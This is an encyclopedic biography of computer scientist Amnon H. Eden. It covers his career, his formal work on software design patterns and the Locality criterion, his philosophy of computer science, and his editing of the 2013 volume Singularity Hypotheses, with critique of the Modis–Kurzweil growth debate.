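# Amnon H. Eden: software design research, Singularity Hypotheses and Sapience.org

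## Education, university posts and later career

Amnon H. Eden is a computer scientist who taught at the University of Essex from 2002 to 2015. Most of his research concerns software design, or how the parts of a program fit together, rather than the individual lines of code. He has also written on the philosophy of computer science, a field concerned with whether computing is mathematics, engineering or a natural science, what kind of thing a program is, and what a proof of a program's correctness establishes.

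Eden's place in the history of the AI-risk debate rests mainly on the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer published in April 2013. He was its first-named editor, and he and three co-editors asked computer scientists, philosophers, physicists, biologists and economists to assess the idea of a technological singularity. This is a supposed turning point, which forecasters often put near the middle of this century, when superintelligence changes human affairs beyond prediction. Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of any human, in either machines or enhanced humans. Two years after the book came out, Eden started a thinktank, Sapience.org, to advise policy makers on AI and similar technologies.

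Eden specialized in program structure, an unusual background for an editor of *Singularity Hypotheses*, but he also had some grounding in philosophy and AI. He studied philosophy and cognitive psychology, wrote his first thesis on machine learning, and by 2007 was publishing in a journal for both philosophers of mind and AI researchers.

Most public information about Eden's career comes from him, through his personal website, Eden Study, or the short biographical notes that authors supply to publishers. Outside records confirm the date of his doctoral thesis, his department at Essex and one company directorship. Eden is the only source for the year he left Essex and for his job at the start-up EncrypGen, though neither claim is implausible.

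### Tel Aviv University

Eden earned all his degrees at Tel Aviv University, where he was in the fourth class of a small interdisciplinary programme for outstanding students. Now called the Adi Lautman programme, it admits fifteen people a year based on exam scores, an essay and an interview. Students set their own curriculum with a mentor's help, and the four years lead directly to a master's degree, which probably explains why Eden lists no bachelor's.

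The programme was Yehuda Elkana's when Eden was a student. According to *Professor Amnon H. Eden*, a biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with existential risks, the programme guided and paid for his studies in mathematics, cognitive science, artificial intelligence and philosophy. On Eden Study, he adds the brain sciences, semantics and ontology, the branch of philosophy that deals with what kinds of things exist. Years later, he was writing papers on the ontology of computer programs.

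Eden's 1994 master's thesis in machine learning was titled *Supervised Learning of Natural Concepts*. In supervised learning, a program uses labelled examples to learn how to label new ones. Natural concepts, in the sense Eden took from psychology, are everyday categories such as "bird" or "chair". People learn them quickly and without definitions, even though the categories are noisy and have no sharp boundaries. A definition of "bird" that requires flight excludes penguins, for example, and broadening it to include them tends to admit things that aren't birds. Eden asked whether a machine could learn such categories too. According to his description on Eden Study, his approach built on what psychologists and philosophers of mind had found out about how humans learn them. Tel Aviv University awarded the degree cum laude.

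Eden then turned to software engineering for his doctorate, specifically to design patterns, which are named, reusable solutions to recurring problems in structuring a program. Programmers in the 1990s learned patterns from catalogues, of which the best known was the 1994 book by Erich Gamma and three colleagues, together nicknamed the Gang of Four. The catalogues described each pattern in prose, with diagrams and sample code, and readers could disagree about whether a program followed a pattern or whether one pattern was only a special case of another. Eden (2000) set out to replace the prose with exact descriptions in *Precise specification of design patterns and tool support in their application*.

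The dissertation pursued that goal in two ways. The first, more practical approach combined an algorithmic language for writing down a pattern with a "patterns wizard", a tool to help programmers apply it. For the second, Eden (2000) devised LePUS, a logic language with a graphical form, which later developed into the LePUS3 notation of his Essex years.

Eden dates his doctorate to 2000, but the Lifeboat Foundation dates it to 2001. The earlier year has much better support. The computer science bibliography dblp, which Eden does not run, lists his thesis under 2000. *A Theory of Object-Oriented Design* (Eden, 2002), the article published closest to the event, also gives 2000, in both the author's note and the list of references. The university may have conferred the degree some months after he submitted the thesis, but no record shows this, and 2001 may be a mistake.

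### Early posts in Israel, Denmark, Sweden and Canada

Eden began teaching before he completed his doctorate. According to the teaching record on Eden Study, he taught first at the College of Management in Tel Aviv in 1997–98, then in the computer science department at Aarhus University in Denmark in 1998–99, and at Uppsala University in Sweden in 1999–2000. At the College of Management he chaired a software engineering programme, which he called a "transition programme" in 2002 and the Lifeboat Foundation calls a diploma programme. Both labels would suit a course for people entering the profession from other fields.

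Eden wrote at least part of his Tel Aviv dissertation while in Scandinavia, and his publications support this. In 1999 Uppsala's Department of Information Technology issued a technical report by Eden, Yoram Hirshfeld and Amiram Yehudai on the mathematics of design patterns. That August, Eden and Hirshfeld, a Tel Aviv academic, had a paper on LePUS at a workshop in Ronneby, in southern Sweden. When Eden published the theory as a full article in 2002, he thanked Hirshfeld for significant contributions and Björn Victor of Uppsala for detailed comments.

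On Eden Study, Eden includes the Technion, in Israel, and Concordia University, in Montreal, among the places where he held academic posts, but he gives no dates for either. The most likely time for the Concordia post is between Uppsala and Essex. According to the site's publication list, he attended a workshop in Toronto in May 2001 and a conference at Concordia that November, and the Lifeboat Foundation names Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council among his funders. This evidence suggests a post around 2001 but doesn't prove one, since people travel to conferences and visitors can receive grants.

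### The University of Essex, 2002 to 2015

Eden had a long appointment at the University of Essex, but his own pages give different dates for it. The biography on his Eden Study site says he was a lecturer in computer science and director of undergraduate studies there from 2002 to 2015, while the teaching record on the same site lists Essex only for 2013–15. The 2002 start must be right, because the author's note Eden supplied that year already places him in the Essex computer science department. The department also issued a technical report by him and Tom Mens in November 2005, and *Three Paradigms of Computer Science* (Eden, 2007) gives the same affiliation. The shorter span may be the period when he directed undergraduate studies. This is a guess, and it would fit with his giving a single pair of dates for both jobs.

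Lecturer is the correct title for Eden's post at Essex, though sources differ. Eden uses "lecturer", while the Lifeboat Foundation uses "Professor" in the heading of its biography and "assistant professor" in the text. Lecturer and assistant professor describe the same job here, since a British lecturer holds the lowest permanent academic rank, roughly equivalent to an American assistant professor. In Britain, however, "professor" is the title of the highest academic rank, and no Essex document supports it for Eden. Whoever wrote the heading was probably following the American habit of calling any university teacher "professor".

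PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Eden in Essex's School of Philosophy and Art History, under a catch-all heading for postdocs, visitors and other faculty. But the university's research repository files the opening chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2013), under the School of Computer Science and Electronic Engineering. If even his writing on the singularity was classed as computer science, he probably did not hold a post in philosophy, though he may have had an informal association with the philosophers.

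Eden supervised 32 master's and doctoral students over his teaching career, according to Eden Study. Two of them, Epameinondas (Notis) Gasparis and Jonathan Nicholson, worked with him on LePUS3 and became regular co-authors.

Eden reports on Eden Study that he raised a total of over 200,000 US dollars in research funding from 1989 to 2010. That period starts five years before his master's degree, so the figure presumably includes some support he had as a student. Besides the Canadian council, the Lifeboat Foundation lists the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the European Science Foundation and the Eshkol Fund as funders. In 2012–13 the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gave 203,470 dollars to a project on security patterns, which are design patterns for protecting a program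 against attack. Eden writes that he "co-raised" this sum, which roughly matched his total for the previous two decades. The award came while *Singularity Hypotheses* was in press. He was still working mainly on software at the time, alongside his singularity work.

Two positions outside the university connected him to philosophers. One was associate editor of *Minds and Machines*, a journal on artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science. The Lifeboat Foundation mentions the post in the present tense and *Amnon H. Eden*, an author's note on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, mentions it in the past tense, but neither gives dates. His contributions to the journal run from 2007 to 2011 and roughly indicate when he was most involved. They include the 2007 article on the paradigms of computer science, a 2007 review of a collection of Alan Turing's writings, a 2010 review of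 Susan Schneider's *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, and the 2011 introduction to a special issue on the philosophy of computer science.

The other position was a fellowship at the Center for Inquiry in Amherst, New York, an organisation that promotes science and secular humanism. Eden gave it as his only affiliation at the top of the 2002 article. He mentioned Essex only in the note at the end, where he also described himself as a research scholar of the center. The title page of his 2007 paper on the paradigms lists both institutions, Essex first, so the association lasted at least five years. It is unclear how much time he spent in Amherst, if any.

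Eden was at Essex until 2015. That November he gave a talk on the disruptive potential of artificial intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Studies of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he also lists a fellowship. By then he was at Sapience.org, which he dates to the same year and where he holds the title of principal scientist.

### Company work

Eden began working in industry before he had a degree. He dates his start as a programmer to 1992, two years before his master's thesis, and on Eden Study he describes a consulting practice whose clients included start-ups, multinationals and hedge funds in Tel Aviv, London and East Anglia. He helped some firms move to object-oriented programming, in which a program is a collection of "classes" that bundle data with the operations on it. His research on design patterns concerned programs of this kind. He also chose and implemented machine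 learning algorithms for clients, so he continued to do some work on the subject of his first thesis even in the years when he published mostly on software. He says he has worked in fourteen programming languages, from COBOL and Fortran to Java and PROLOG.

From 2017 to 2019 he was director of technology at EncrypGen, a start-up whose founder and chief executive is a philosopher and retired attorney, according to the University at Buffalo's *David Koepsell*. EncrypGen built a marketplace for genetic data on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can secretly change it. Williams's *First Blockchain-based Genomic Data Marketplace Launches*, in the magazine *The Scientist*, reported that people could sell researchers access to their genomic and other health data through the service, with identifying details removed. Several new companies were then promising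 to give individuals control over who used their data, and Williams wrote that EncrypGen was apparently the first of them to reach the stage of sharing genomic information.

Eden describes himself as the founder of Moneta Sapiens Ltd, his latest company. Companies House, the British company register, lists him as a director from 12 December 2023 in its *Company Overview for MONETA SAPIENS LTD (15346856)*. The name fits his current research, as *moneta* is Latin for a mint or coined money. On Eden Study, he lists his current interests as machine learning, artificial general intelligence, computer trading, cryptocurrency and the "utility value" of currencies. In 2024 he and Yaron Katzir published a technical report on the utility value of currencies through Sapience.org. He also remains involved in software design. In November 2024 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization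 invited him to present his Locality criterion, a test for design statements that dates from his Essex years.

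## Research on software design and the philosophy of computer science

Eden's software research concerns statements about a program's structure, such as "this program has three layers" or "these classes follow the Factory Method pattern". He wanted to write such statements in logic so that a tool could check them against the source code. That work led him to ask how architectural statements differ from statements about detailed design, and later what a program is.

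### Design patterns, LePUS and Codecharts

In his dissertation, Eden sought exact descriptions of the Gang of Four's patterns and the smallest set of building blocks that would cover large parts of their catalogue. He had first attempted exact description three years earlier, when Eden, Gil and Yehudai (1997) wrote patterns as algorithms in a metaprogramming language, which is used for programs that write or alter other programs. Their prototype tool could carry out the algorithm on an existing program, so the programmer did not have to add the classes and methods by hand. They presented the work at the IEEE conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), and it won the conference's Most Influential Paper award in 2011 (ASE, *Most Influencial Papers*).

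An algorithm of this kind puts a pattern into a program, but it doesn't settle whether a program already contains one. LePUS, the logic language of the dissertation, is better suited to that question because its formulas describe the finished arrangement of classes and methods. Take Factory Method, a pattern for programs that create objects without fixing their exact class in advance. In an office program, the "new document" command might go to a letter factory or a spreadsheet factory, each of which makes its own kind of document. In 2003 Eden and Kazman, in *Architecture, Design, Implementation*, gave a LePUS formula for the pattern in five parts:

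- Three declarations introduce a set of product classes, a set of factory classes and a set of factory methods.
- A fourth condition requires the factory methods to share one signature, so that the program can call any of them in the same way, and pairs them one-to-one with the factories.
- The last condition pairs the factory methods one-to-one with the products.

The formula sets no number of products, so a program with two satisfies it and so does a program with two hundred.

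Checking a program against a formula requires a simplified picture of the program, which Eden and Hirshfeld called a design model. It consists of the program's classes and methods, called atoms, and the relations between them. Eden and Kazman's example is a short Java program in which the class BorderDecorator inherits from the class Decorator, and BorderDecorator's Draw method calls Decorator's. Its design model includes the entries Inherit(BorderDecorator, Decorator) and Invoke(BorderDecorator.Draw, Decorator.Draw). The program satisfies the formula Inherit(x, y), where x and y are blanks, because filling them with BorderDecorator and Decorator gives the first of these entries. Checking a whole pattern works the same way, with more blanks and conditions.

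Eden, Gasparis and Nicholson called LePUS3's diagrams "Codecharts", also the title of Eden's book on the notation. With Kazman, they also automated the checking. In a 2013 case study, the four compared the design model of part of java.awt, Java's standard library for windows and buttons, with a chart of the Composite pattern, which lets a program treat a group of objects as a single object. The library satisfied the pattern. This was expected, since java.awt is a stock example of Composite, but the study showed that the method worked on code its inventors had not written.

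Design models record only structure. A program can have exactly the classes and calls a pattern requires and still give wrong answers or run too slowly.

### The Locality criterion

Eden and Kazman thought that software architecture, design and implementation differ in kind, although software engineers often use the terms as if they differed only in detail, with architecture the least detailed. Architecture documents often contain performance goals and design constraints that are not explicit anywhere in the code, so they can't be produced by leaving out details of the code. The Locality criterion was one of the two criteria Eden and Kazman proposed for making the distinction.

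One design model expands another if it contains everything in the other, and possibly more. A statement is local if, whenever it is true of a design model, it is also true of every expansion of that model. Roughly, "somewhere in this program there is a…" is local and "everywhere in this program…" is not.

Layering fails the test for locality because adding one module can break the layering rule, even when the existing modules are unchanged. Under this rule, each element must belong to exactly one layer and may depend only on elements in its own layer or a lower one. In symbols, if Depends(x, y), then Layer(x) ≥ Layer(y). Suppose a shop's program has a storage layer at the bottom, pricing rules above it and screens on top. If a programmer adds a storage module that calls one of the screens, the program no longer satisfies the rule.

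The statement "This program contains an instance of Factory Method" is local, because a program that has factories, factory methods and products in the right relations still has them after a new module is added, whatever that module does. The rule "every document must come from a factory" is not local, because a new module could create a document directly.

The other half of the answer is a distinction that Eden and Kazman adapted from philosophy. An intensional definition gives a condition, as when one defines a prime number by its divisors, while an extensional definition lists the members, as the North Atlantic Treaty does for NATO. In their version, a statement is intensional if it has infinitely many possible instances and extensional otherwise. The two tests together give what they called the intension/locality thesis:

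| Kind of statement | Infinitely many possible instances? | Survives every expansion? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | No | Layering rule |
| Design | Yes | Yes | Factory Method |
| Implementation | No | Yes | A Java program |

Programs are in the bottom row because Eden and Kazman define a program as a specification with exactly one design model. This holds even for C++ templates, which seem general because a programmer can reuse one template for many types of data.

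The thesis seems to have attracted little published criticism, and the hard cases come mainly from Eden and Kazman themselves. One is a program that is layered except in a single module. They say that either the program does not satisfy the layering rule or the module does not belong to the program. They admit that this is counter-intuitive but think it useful, since an exception to an architectural rule deserves separate treatment. Whether a program satisfies the rule can then depend on where one draws the program's boundary, which the criterion does not specify.

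The Law of Demeter, a rule of thumb that restricts a method to calling on objects closely associated with its own class, is another awkward case. Its inventors meant it as design advice, but Eden and Kazman reclassify it as architecture because it is non-local, meaning that a few lines of new code anywhere can break it. They conclude that a project adopting the rule must enforce it throughout. The same reasoning would cover "no class has more than twenty methods", which few architects would put in an architecture document. Eden and Kazman also deny that "tasks A and B run on the same machine" is architectural, although such a decision may be very expensive to reverse. The criterion therefore looks more reliable for identifying rules that need to be enforced across a whole program than for identifying the most important decisions.

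Class diagrams, the boxes and arrows many programmers use to sketch a design, are also hard to classify. A diagram allows additional classes, so it has infinitely many instances, but only in the trivial sense that any fragment of code does. Eden and Kazman put diagrams in a separate category, "quasi-extensional", for specifications with a single smallest model that all their other models expand. By 2006, Eden, Hirshfeld and Kazman were listing class diagrams among implementation statements.

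Eden (2005) recast the criterion as advice about timing. Strategic decisions, such as the choice of an architectural style or application framework, are non-local and have consequences throughout a program, so a team should make them early. Tactical decisions, such as the use of a pattern, have local effects and should come later. He also applied the criterion to architectural mismatch, in which components work separately but not together, and found that the assumptions that cause it are non-local. For example, a component written on the assumption that nothing else controls the program's main loop will fail when combined with another that makes the same assumption.

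Some practitioners liked the distinction. Microsoft's *The Formal Goodness of Agile Software Architecture*, a developer's blog post, calls it simple and elegant and says it explains what the developer had seen in agile projects, where teams build software in short cycles and put off decisions until they need to make them.

On 11 November 2024, two decades after the 2003 paper, Eden (2024) presented the criterion to the working group drafting ISO/IEC/IEEE 42024, an international standard on the basic vocabulary and concepts of architecture for software, enterprises and other systems. He supported the draft's distinction between architecture and design, and again used architectural mismatch as an example. The comment period on the group's committee draft had already closed on 16 October, according to the standards catalogue Genorma.

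National bodies voted on the standard's next draft between November 2025 and 6 February 2026, according to the catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue page, *Enterprise, systems and software — Architecture fundamentals*, still listed the standard as a draft in the enquiry phase. Eden writes that the draft includes his criterion in two annexes, but he doesn't say whether they are normative, which would bind anyone claiming to follow the standard, or only informative.

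### Three paradigms of computer science

Eden's work on patterns assumes that one can learn something about a program by reasoning in logic, though computer scientists have long disagreed about how much. In 2007 Eden traced the dispute to three "paradigms", a term he took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The three-way division came from Peter Wegner, who in 1976 had matched science to the 1950s, mathematics to the 1960s and engineering to the 1970s. Eden added an account of what each paradigm's adherents believe a program is and how they think one can know what it will do.

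He first distinguished two senses of "program". A program-script is text in a programming language, and a program-process is what happens when a computer executes that text. For example, a short Lisp script multiplies two numbers and adds three, and running it on 4 and 5 produces a process that ends in 23. The script is inert, while a process has a beginning and an end and can move a robot's arm.

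In the rationalist paradigm, computer science is a branch of mathematics. Tony Hoare, its best-known advocate, held that programs are mathematical expressions and should be proved correct. He thought little of experiments because he believed nobody could generalize from their results. Eden points out that this view, combined with the belief that mathematical objects exist eternally, leads to the odd conclusion that the makers of Windows XP discovered it rather than invented it. He found no theorist who explicitly drew that conclusion.

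The technocratic paradigm treats computer science as engineering. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made its main argument in 1979, when they wrote that the specification of a real operating system fills volumes that no one believes are complete. Without a complete specification, there is nothing to prove a program correct against. Engineers should therefore test software, for example by running the software for a microwave oven ten thousand times and calculating how often it fails. On this view, a script is just data, and no abstract "program" exists beyond it. Eden largely assembled this last position himself, starting from a remark at a 1968 NATO conference, and he concedes that its supposed adherents never explicitly committed to any metaphysics.

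Eden defends the scientific paradigm, which he associates mostly with artificial intelligence. Under this paradigm, computer science is a natural science that combines proof with experiment, much as physics does. When a test fails, the programmer changes the program, but when an experiment fails, the scientist questions the theory, as physicists would have questioned general relativity if Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements of starlight had contradicted it.

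Why would anyone need experiments on something that people wrote themselves? Eden's answer is that even small programs can be unpredictable. Some rewrite their own instructions as they run, as certain computer viruses do. Others are chaotic. His example is a program that repeatedly applies the formula

State(n+1) = r × State(n) × (1 − State(n))

For some values of r above 3, two starting values that differ only in the sixth decimal place produce very different values within a few dozen steps, so the way to find out what the program will do is to run it.

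Eden draws too strong a conclusion from this. He writes at one point that for almost all programs "a priori knowledge about them is unattainable", meaning knowledge from reasoning alone. His own formula is a counterexample, because if r is at most 4 and the starting value lies between 0 and 1, a line of algebra proves that every later value does too. We can therefore be certain that a chaotic program stays within its limits without knowing its value at step 1,000. His formal summary of the scientific position is more careful and allows for some knowledge of this kind. Later practice supports the careful version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, combining logical and statistical methods has made it possible to formally check systems as large as Facebook's platform. This also weakens the argument that real software is too complex for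 proof.

Eden makes the even bolder claim that program-processes belong in the same category as mental processes. He argues that a program-process exists for a limited time, has no physical substance, has physical effects, consumes energy, depends on a machine and behaves nonlinearly, and that mental processes have all six properties. Numbers and other mathematical objects lack most of them, and Eden thinks that data alone cannot account for a process's effects on the world. But sharing these properties does not prove that program-processes and mental processes have the same nature, and some of the properties are disputed. A materialist could reply that the electrical activity in the chip consumes all the energy and causes all the effects, which would leave no non-physical process to classify.

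Eden ends the article by attacking the technocrats, whom he blames for removing theory from university courses and for decades of unreliable software. He cites a survey of 5,453 software engineering papers from 1993 to 2002 in which fewer than 2% reported a controlled experiment. The survey is good evidence that the field neglected experiments, but much weaker evidence that this neglect made software unreliable, because programs, as Eden himself says, also became vastly larger and more complex over the same decades.

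The most substantial reply was *Problems for a Philosophy of Software Engineering* (Gruner, 2011), published in a special issue of *Minds and Machines* that Eden edited. Gruner, a software engineer at the University of Pretoria, objected that Eden had treated software engineering as uniform, when the field was itself divided between "humanists", who favoured agile methods centred on people, and "formalists", who favoured a regulated engineering process. Gruner also doubted that computer science resembled physics, calling the analogy "more wishful thinking than observable reality", at least for the time being.

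One of Gruner's anonymous reviewers went further and suggested that the technocratic paradigm was an ideal type with little basis in reality. In an October 2010 email to Gruner, Eden answered that it was "live and kicking" and had all but taken over the field, at least in decisions about funding. The two claims could both be true, because funders can favour practical results without believing that programs don't exist, and Eden had the least evidence that people held that belief.

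### Work with Raymond Turner

Eden's main collaborator in philosophy was Raymond Turner, a colleague in the Essex computer science department, and their work together grew partly out of the design research. In *Towards an Ontology of Software Design* (2005), Eden and Turner presented the intension/locality thesis to a philosophical audience, now more cautiously calling it a hypothesis. They described the history of programming languages as largely an interaction between design and ontology, in which programmers needed new concepts, such as objects and classes, to solve problems, and language designers supplied them.

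Two more papers followed in 2007. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, one was about whether programs, hardware and metaprograms fit into a meaningful taxonomy, what kinds of things programs commit us to, and why there are so many programming languages. The other was about the ontology of programming languages. Turner and Eden drew on it in 2008 when they wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's first entry on the philosophy of computer science.

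The entry mostly lists open questions. One of the clearest is program identity, or when two programs count as the same. The entry gives two programs for computing a factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to a given one. The first calls itself repeatedly with smaller numbers, and the second uses a loop. They are the same program if a program's meaning is the mathematical function it computes, but different programs if its meaning includes the steps of the computation. The entry similarly holds that what exists in a programming language depends on how much detail one's account of meaning includes, so a language has several ontologies.

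The entry also casts doubt on sharp lines between specifications and programs, since "today's specification languages frequently become tomorrow's programming languages". Five years earlier, Eden and Kazman had drawn such a line by defining a program as a specification with exactly one design model. That definition works within their theory, but it presupposes a list of which languages count as programming languages, and the list changes over time.

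Eden is no longer an author of the encyclopedia's entry, *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. Its listed authors were Turner and Nicola Angius by 2017, according to Philosophie.ch's *Nicola Angius*, and Giuseppe Primiero had joined them by 2021. The latest revision (Angius, Primiero and Turner, 2025), published on 3 February 2025, still divides the field into mathematics, engineering and science, and cites Eden's 2007 article in setting out this division.

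## Editing Singularity Hypotheses, 2009 to 2013

Eden took up the singularity because he was dissatisfied with the arguments about it. Eden (2016) recalled in *The Singularity Controversy* that critics had made many valid points by 2009, but that it was still unclear which claim they were attacking. Some advocates expected intelligent machines and others expected enhanced humans. They also disagreed about whether the singularity would be an event or a long period, and whether singularities had happened before.

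Eden began with a conference track, which by November 2008 had a place on the programme of the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) in Barcelona in July 2009. Johnny Søraker, later a co-editor of the book, was helping to run another track there, on computer ethics. ECAP's call for papers for Eden's track, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, listed eight topics. Half concerned accelerating progress, especially the Law of Accelerating Returns, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that information technology improves exponentially. For the second track, in Munich in October 2010, Eden's *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* (2010) added "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

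Speakers came from Dartmouth College and the Singularity Institute, an American group concerned with AI risk that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They discussed how to estimate the risks and whether an AI arms race might resemble the Cold War. Eden reports that no participant thought AI risks should be ignored, but people who held that view had little reason to attend. Carl Shulman, who had spoken in Barcelona, had a further motive for promoting the Munich track. He wrote in *Singularity call for papers*, on the forum LessWrong, that good papers could help "legitimate and cultivate the field" and that poor ones could do the reverse.

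Eden also gave a talk in Barcelona with James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. They focused on intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise human intelligence. Eden and Moor (2009) argued that some enhancements can be "neither understood nor cogently evaluated". They named two paradoxes, one about an "intelligence horizon" and one about value. The first is presumably that we can't grasp what a far greater intelligence would be like until we have it, and the second that enhancement might change the values we would use to judge it. Eden and Moor concluded that it was unclear in what sense "strong transhumanism" could or should be a well-defined goal.

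### Making the book

In 2010 Eden and three philosophers, Moor, Søraker and Eric Steinhart, invited essays for a book. They asked for abstracts by January 2011 and essays of around 7,000 words by the end of September 2011. Their blog post *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010) quoted an essay in which the philosopher David Chalmers urged readers to take the argument for a singularity seriously. The post cited the essay as "this volume/forthcoming", so the editors may have hoped to print it. The essay appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* instead. Chalmers is not among the book's contributors, although Eden later wrote that the editors had invited virtually everyone who had studied the subject.

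The editors gave contributors fifteen questions, several of which Eden had already posed in his Munich talk. They included what exactly the claim is, what could refute it, whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is anything like a law of physics, and whether it makes sense to speak of a singularity in chess alone. The working title was *The Singularity Hypothesis*, which still appears on Steinhart's contents page. The plural fits better because the editors had concluded that there were at least two hypotheses.

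Writers cite the same edition of *Singularity Hypotheses* as 2012 or 2013 because Springer's copyright notice is dated 2012, but the ebook came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardback ten days later. The Essex repository has two entries for the overview chapter, one for each year.

After the overview come nineteen essays in four parts, most of them followed by a short commentary.

| Part | Essays | Commentaries |
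|---|---|---|
| I. A singularity of artificial superintelligence | 4 | 5 |
| II. Concerns about artificial superintelligence | 5 | 4 |
| III. A singularity of posthuman superintelligence | 4 | 3 |
| IV. Skepticism | 6 | 9 |

Eden later wrote that every essay had a rebuttal, but the contents page of *Singularity Hypotheses* lists no commentary for chapters 7 and 14. It lists 21 commentaries in all, including two each for four essays. The sceptics had the largest section of the book, but their essays also got the most replies on average, many from leading advocates. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of a singularity, replied to three of the six sceptical essays.

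Chapter 14, by David Roden, could have used a critic. It addresses nearly the same problem as Eden and Moor's talk but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Roden agrees that nobody can predict what posthumans, the radically altered descendants of humans, would be like, but he thinks people could evaluate them once they existed. He concludes that anyone with a moral interest in judging posthumans has an interest in helping to create them or in becoming one. Roden answers the objection that this might go very badly by arguing that good evidence of danger won't be available until the technology is nearly ready. This answer is weak because it would justify approaching almost any unknown hazard to see it better.

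### The Argument from Acceleration

Eden wrote the overview with Steinhart, Moor and the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce. They summarized the advocates' main case as an "Argument from Acceleration":

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, it will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
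4. Such a transformation is therefore likely.

The conclusion may not be probable even if each premise is fairly probable. If the second and third premises each have a 70% chance of being right, the argument supports only about a 49% chance of the transformation.

Two contributors on opposite sides of the debate cast doubt on the first premise. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who expected machines to overtake humans within a few decades, found that the intervals between notable events in human history had been shrinking towards zero, but asked whether this was only a by-product of how people remember the past. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks the singularity is impossible, raised the same doubt about his own data.

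Most critics attack the second premise. Some expect an ecological and economic collapse, as in the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, and Modis expects progress to level off. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, two cognitive scientists, think AI research slows itself down by discovering how much it has left to do. They measure a machine's distance from human intelligence as

D = Σ(1 − b)

where b is its performance on one mental process, from 0 for hopeless to 1 for human level, and the sum covers every process that researchers are working on. Each b improves with time, but research also uncovers new processes, and in their examples D ends up rising. As they acknowledge, D covers only the known processes. It can therefore rise while machines improve at everything, simply because researchers have a longer list.

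Several critics argue against the third premise by calling the singularity a religious idea. That may explain why some people believe in it, but a belief with religious roots can still be true. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts that great changes may come and denies only that they would matter more than earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

The overview separates two scenarios that the argument conflates. One is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and each generation arrives faster than the last. The other is the rise of posthumans through IA and other enhancements. The distinction matters because an intelligence explosion requires only that machines become good enough at designing their successors, not that technology in general keep accelerating. Evidence about economic growth or population therefore has limited bearing on it.

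Whole-brain emulations (working copies of human brains in software) don't fit neatly into either scenario. The editors put them with the posthumans because they would come from people. But they would run on computers, and Randal Koene, who argues for building them, thinks they might hold values humans find alien, which is also the main worry about artificial minds.

The overview required both acceleration and discontinuity for a manuscript to count as being about the singularity. Eden added superintelligence as a third condition in 2016.

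### Modis, Kurzweil and Vinge

Modis wrote his essay, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", against Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows an S-curve, since its rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much is left:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. An S-curve looks exponential at first. Modis calculated that it differs from an exponential by 15% when it reaches 13% of its ceiling, and by then anyone can tell them apart. At that point, the ceiling is less than eight times the current level. After examining American oil production, Moore's law and world population, he concluded that the ceiling would be at most fourteen times the level at which growth starts to transform society.

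The arithmetic is right, but it works only if we know where we are on the curve. A process at a thousandth of its ceiling also looks exponential, and it can still grow a thousandfold. Modis excludes such cases by arguing that a process below about a tenth of its potential can't yet have a serious effect on society. His own forecast for chips counts against this. He allowed at most another eightfold increase in transistors, at a time when large chips had a few billion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that by 2022 the best circuits had 114 billion.

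Modis also thought growth was ending elsewhere. He wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans are now online. Because an S-curve fitted past American GDP better than an exponential did, he inferred that growth would slow from 2013. He also thought that society sometimes regulates itself without anyone planning it. For example, American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades after the mid-1920s, although the number of cars kept rising.

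Modis's most ambitious test used 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He assumed that all were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next. Under these assumptions, milestones that come closer together must each bring more change. An exponential fitted to these data put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. An S-curve put them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone by 2012 and preferred the S-curve. The exponential has clearly failed, but the S-curve looks doubtful too, because anyone compiling the list today would probably include a milestone for AI well before 2033.

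Kurzweil replied that Modis had attacked a claim he never made. His law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technology, so road deaths, GDP and the number of Internet users, which has to level off, are irrelevant. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that when one reaches its limit, another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, and the cost of a calculation continues to fall exponentially. As evidence that software improves too, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

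Modis had anticipated part of this by arguing that a series of S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens in the end. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant, but he accepted that physics sets an ultimate limit and put it trillions of times above current performance. So they disagree mainly about where the limit is. Kurzweil at least based his estimate on the physics of computation, while Modis inferred his from the shape of past curves, which can't show how high the limit is.

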